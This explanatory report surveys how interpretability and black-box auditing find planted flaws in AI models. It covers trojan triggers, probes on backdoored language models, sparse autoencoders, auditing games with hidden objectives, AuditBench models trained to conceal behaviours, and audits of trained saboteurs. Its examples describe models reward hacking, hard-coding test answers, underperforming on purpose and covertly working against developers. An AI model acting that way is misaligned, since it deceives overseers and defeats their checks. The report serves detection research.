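The most informative tests compare investigators who have interpretability tools with others who can only query the model. Suppose a contractor plants a hidden rule in the lender's network and 20 reviewers look for it, ten with circuit diagrams and ten without. If seven of the reviewers with diagrams find the rule, that suggests the diagrams are useful only if fewer of the other ten find it. A good test also includes untouched networks, because otherwise a reviewer who called every network flawed would always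 be right.

Trojans are useful for testing these methods because they show up only on unusual inputs, as many unknown bugs do, and the testers already know what the methods should find. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) calls such tests a basic sanity check, since not every real flaw will resemble a trojan.

### When researchers already know the trigger

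Researchers in the TrojAI programme trained linear probes on backdoored language models to see whether they could detect an active backdoor from the activations. Reese and colleagues report results for the first 40 of 209 models. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a separate probe after every layer to pick out the prompts that contained the trigger and made the model give the planted response.

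They scored the probes by ROC-AUC, the same measure as the AUC used for TrojAI's detectors. Here it is the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. If three triggered prompts score 9, 7 and 4 and three harmless ones score 5, 3 and 1, the triggered prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.89.

Using the best layer for each backdoor gave a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The mean is lower because the backdoors fell into two groups. It was 0.998 for backdoors that the test team had trained to respond directly after the trigger, and 0.865 for those whose response could come anywhere later. These averages imply that the groups were about the same size, so the median mostly describes the easier one. Choosing the best layer by its test score also makes the figures slightly too high.

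A probe could score well by detecting only the last word of the trigger, so in a second version of the experiment the harmless prompts ended with that word too. Probes on the model's input then did no better than guessing, but scores rose over the first few layers and mostly levelled off after the fourth. The best scores were as high as before, so the model itself was combining the words into a signal that a probe could detect.

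All of these probes were trained on prompts that contained the trigger, and a buyer who had such prompts would already know about the backdoor. The results show that an active backdoor can leave a clear trace in the activations. That could help an owner who has discovered a trigger block further uses of it, but it does not mean that a probe would find a backdoor nobody suspects.

The same limitation applies to a comparison of one clean and two backdoored versions of Gemma 2. Each backdoored model gave its own trigger word more attention than the other two models did, but the researchers had to know the word to measure this.

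In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) went further and used what they learned about backdoors to remove them from image classifiers built like language models. They compared each model's activations on the same images with and without the trigger, and averaged the differences to get a single direction. They then removed that direction from the weights. In 33 models whose backdoors had worked at least 90% of the time, the backdoors' average success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

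This is good evidence that the direction controls the backdoor. Karayalçin and colleagues do not offer the method as a defence, because a defender would rarely know the trigger. They also propose a way to detect some stealthy backdoors from the weights alone, which is closer to what a buyer needs.

### A search for a trojan feature

A sparse autoencoder could in principle find a backdoor without anyone knowing the trigger, because it learns features that nobody has named in advance. TrojAI researchers tried this on two small question-answering models, one clean and one backdoored. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on all 12 layers. Some features had recognisable themes, such as quantities, the past or music, but the researchers could not identify one for the backdoor.

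They reasoned that if such a feature existed, the trigger would change the set of active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. They measured how similar two sets were by dividing the number of features in both by the number in at least one. If two texts each activate ten features and share eight of them, the result is 8/12, or 0.67.

In several layers, texts with and without the trigger had less in common in the backdoored model than in the other model. The same was true of pairs of texts that contained no trigger, including some with an unrelated word that the researchers had chosen as a control. The two models therefore differed in a general way that had nothing to do with the trigger. Without the control, the researchers could easily have mistaken this difference for a trojan feature.

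The researchers failed to find the trojan with sparse autoencoders, even though they knew the trigger and could check how the features responded to it. However, an experiment on two models with one backdoor cannot show that sparse autoencoders never find trojans. The researchers suggest using more knowledge of the trojan when training the autoencoder. This might help researchers understand backdoors, but it would not help a buyer who lacks that knowledge.

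### Can people recognise a recovered trigger?

Some methods try to reconstruct a trigger and show it to a person, which is useful only if the person can tell what the reconstruction depicts. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tested nine such methods on an image classifier with 12 known trojans. The triggers were small pictures pasted onto an image, visual styles applied to the image, or everyday objects in the scene.

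The study surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Each group saw the output of one method, or of all nine together, and each person tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people shown the best method's output were right 49% of the time. None of the methods was generally successful when the trigger was a style.

In a 2024 competition on the same classifier, a team led by Jieun Yun beat that record. Reese and colleagues give detailed results for the entry with the second-highest average, which used an image generator to make reconstructed triggers look more natural. Averaging its results by type of trigger shows where it worked:

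| Type of trigger | Average share of people who recognised it | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted picture | 59% | 17–92% |
| Everyday object | 63% | 3–88% |
| Visual style | 12.5% | 5–27% |

For styles, the reconstructions were no more useful than guessing. The result for the object that only 3% of people recognised is more worrying. That is well below chance, so the reconstruction must have pointed people towards a wrong answer.

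The competitors already knew these 12 triggers and could have adjusted their methods to suit them. A second challenge was more realistic, because the organisers kept four other triggers secret. Two of the five entries named all four, two named three and one named only one. This shows that interpretability methods can find planted flaws that investigators do not already know about. But the competitors knew there were four triggers and that all were everyday objects.

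Both methods that found all four can compare the trojaned model with a clean one, which a buyer may not have. One looks for concepts that affect only the trojaned model, and the other looks for differences in the kinds of mistakes the two models make.

### Searching for a hidden objective

A language model's hidden flaw may be a general aim or habit, with no fixed trigger to reconstruct. Researchers run auditing games to test whether investigators can find such flaws. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams investigate the model without knowing the objective.

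In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game in which four teams investigated a model that secretly aimed to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers. Three teams discovered this aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result shows that skilled people can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to measure how much each tool helped, and the teams can't play again once they know the answer.

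AI agents can repeat the game as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, agents played it with chat, interpretability tools and a tool for searching the model's training data. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, partly because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%.

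Anthropic found that interpretability and the training-data search were both key to winning. In one example, an agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. This is a sensible way to use an uncertain explanation, because a false lead wastes some time but does not produce a false conclusion.

These results favour interpretability more than most in this area, but they come from one game. Anthropic used the same game to develop the agents, so they may have performed better on it than they would on a new model. Usually only the developer has access to the training data, so an outside auditor may lack one of the two most useful tools.

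### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on many more models. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or criticising proposals to regulate AI. They made four versions for each behaviour, 56 models in total. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. All 56 models were also trained not to admit to the behaviour. The weaker form of this training used only examples of keeping quiet, and the stronger form also penalised confessions.

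The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. It made 16 attempts on each model, for a total of 896 attempts per tool.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
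| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing system | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box methods, which need no access to the model's activations. They get the model to respond outside its usual role as an assistant, or make it continue from an opening someone else wrote. They helped only when a second model supplied a wide range of prompts, so much of the gain came from trying more prompts.

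The five white-box tools, which read or change the activations, helped in the easiest cases and did harm in the harder ones:

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confessing | Average change in success with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

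These changes almost exactly cancel out. Much of the poor result comes from one tool, which steered models towards honesty. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. The other four white-box tools averaged about 39%, slightly better than chat alone but far behind the best black-box tools. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 points.

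Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but made a large difference on one of the easier models that criticised AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, which gave the agent something to ask about. However, on the same model, the agent succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with each of two black-box tools.

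Another behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it, but a black-box tool revealed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. One likely reason is that three of the five white-box tools read activations from a set of 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts appeared to come from an Anthropic researcher, the behaviour may never have become active. Dormant backdoors present the same problem, because an investigator who reads the activations still has to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

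Sometimes a tool found good evidence that the agent didn't use. Some of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. An autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a person or a more capable agent might have understood what the feature meant. The benchmark results therefore depend on the agent's ability as well as on the tools.

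Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent knew it was looking for one, so the success rates don't measure how often an investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and others showing that narrow training like theirs changes a small, readable part of what a model represents, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out.

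Black-box methods do not always work best. In another 2025 auditing game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Minder and colleagues gave an AI agent the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Like the best methods in the image competition, this method requires an earlier version of the model. Developers normally keep one, so they are better placed than their customers to use interpretability this way.

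### Assessments before release

Tests with planted flaws can show that a method is able to find some flaws. To be useful in a release assessment, the method must also find flaws that ordinary testing has missed in a frontier model, and the evidence for this is much less direct.

Anthropic used its auditing agents to help audit Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in 2025. Two of the agents found notable behaviours. An agent that tests a model through hundreds of parallel conversations contributed findings to the published assessment, including the model's tendency to drift into a "spiritual bliss" state. This was a success for automated testing, but it does not show that interpretability methods revealed anything that could not have been found through conversation.

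Interpretability made a clearer contribution when natural language autoencoders helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian. But the flaw was already visible in the model's answers, so the method did not discover it.

Anthropic has also tested its auditing process on planted flaws. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent audit three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. They caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Including harmless models makes this a better test than AuditBench in one respect, but five models are too few to estimate error rates. An audit that catches half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight. The saboteurs were also not trained to hide what they were doing, so Treutlein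 and colleagues limit their conclusion to overt sabotage.

Some flaws arise in training without being planted, but researchers know them well enough to build detectors for them. One example is reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and probes that can detect it in real time. This is a more realistic case than a planted trigger, although Goodfire sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the result. Like other probes, these are built to detect only what researchers have already identified.

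Outside assessors are beginning to examine frontier models from within the companies that make them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce does interpretability research, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, not a study of model internals.

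Goodfire will examine the models' internals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's researchers will help monitor and debug training runs. They will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could still make the models safer, but outsiders would struggle to judge how much interpretability had contributed.

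METR's task is the closest to finding hidden flaws. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed. Its access includes versions of the model saved during training and records of the model's actions and monitoring. If Goodfire examined the same run without seeing METR's findings, and both published their results, this would allow a rare comparison of interpretability with other methods on a frontier model whose flaws nobody had planted.
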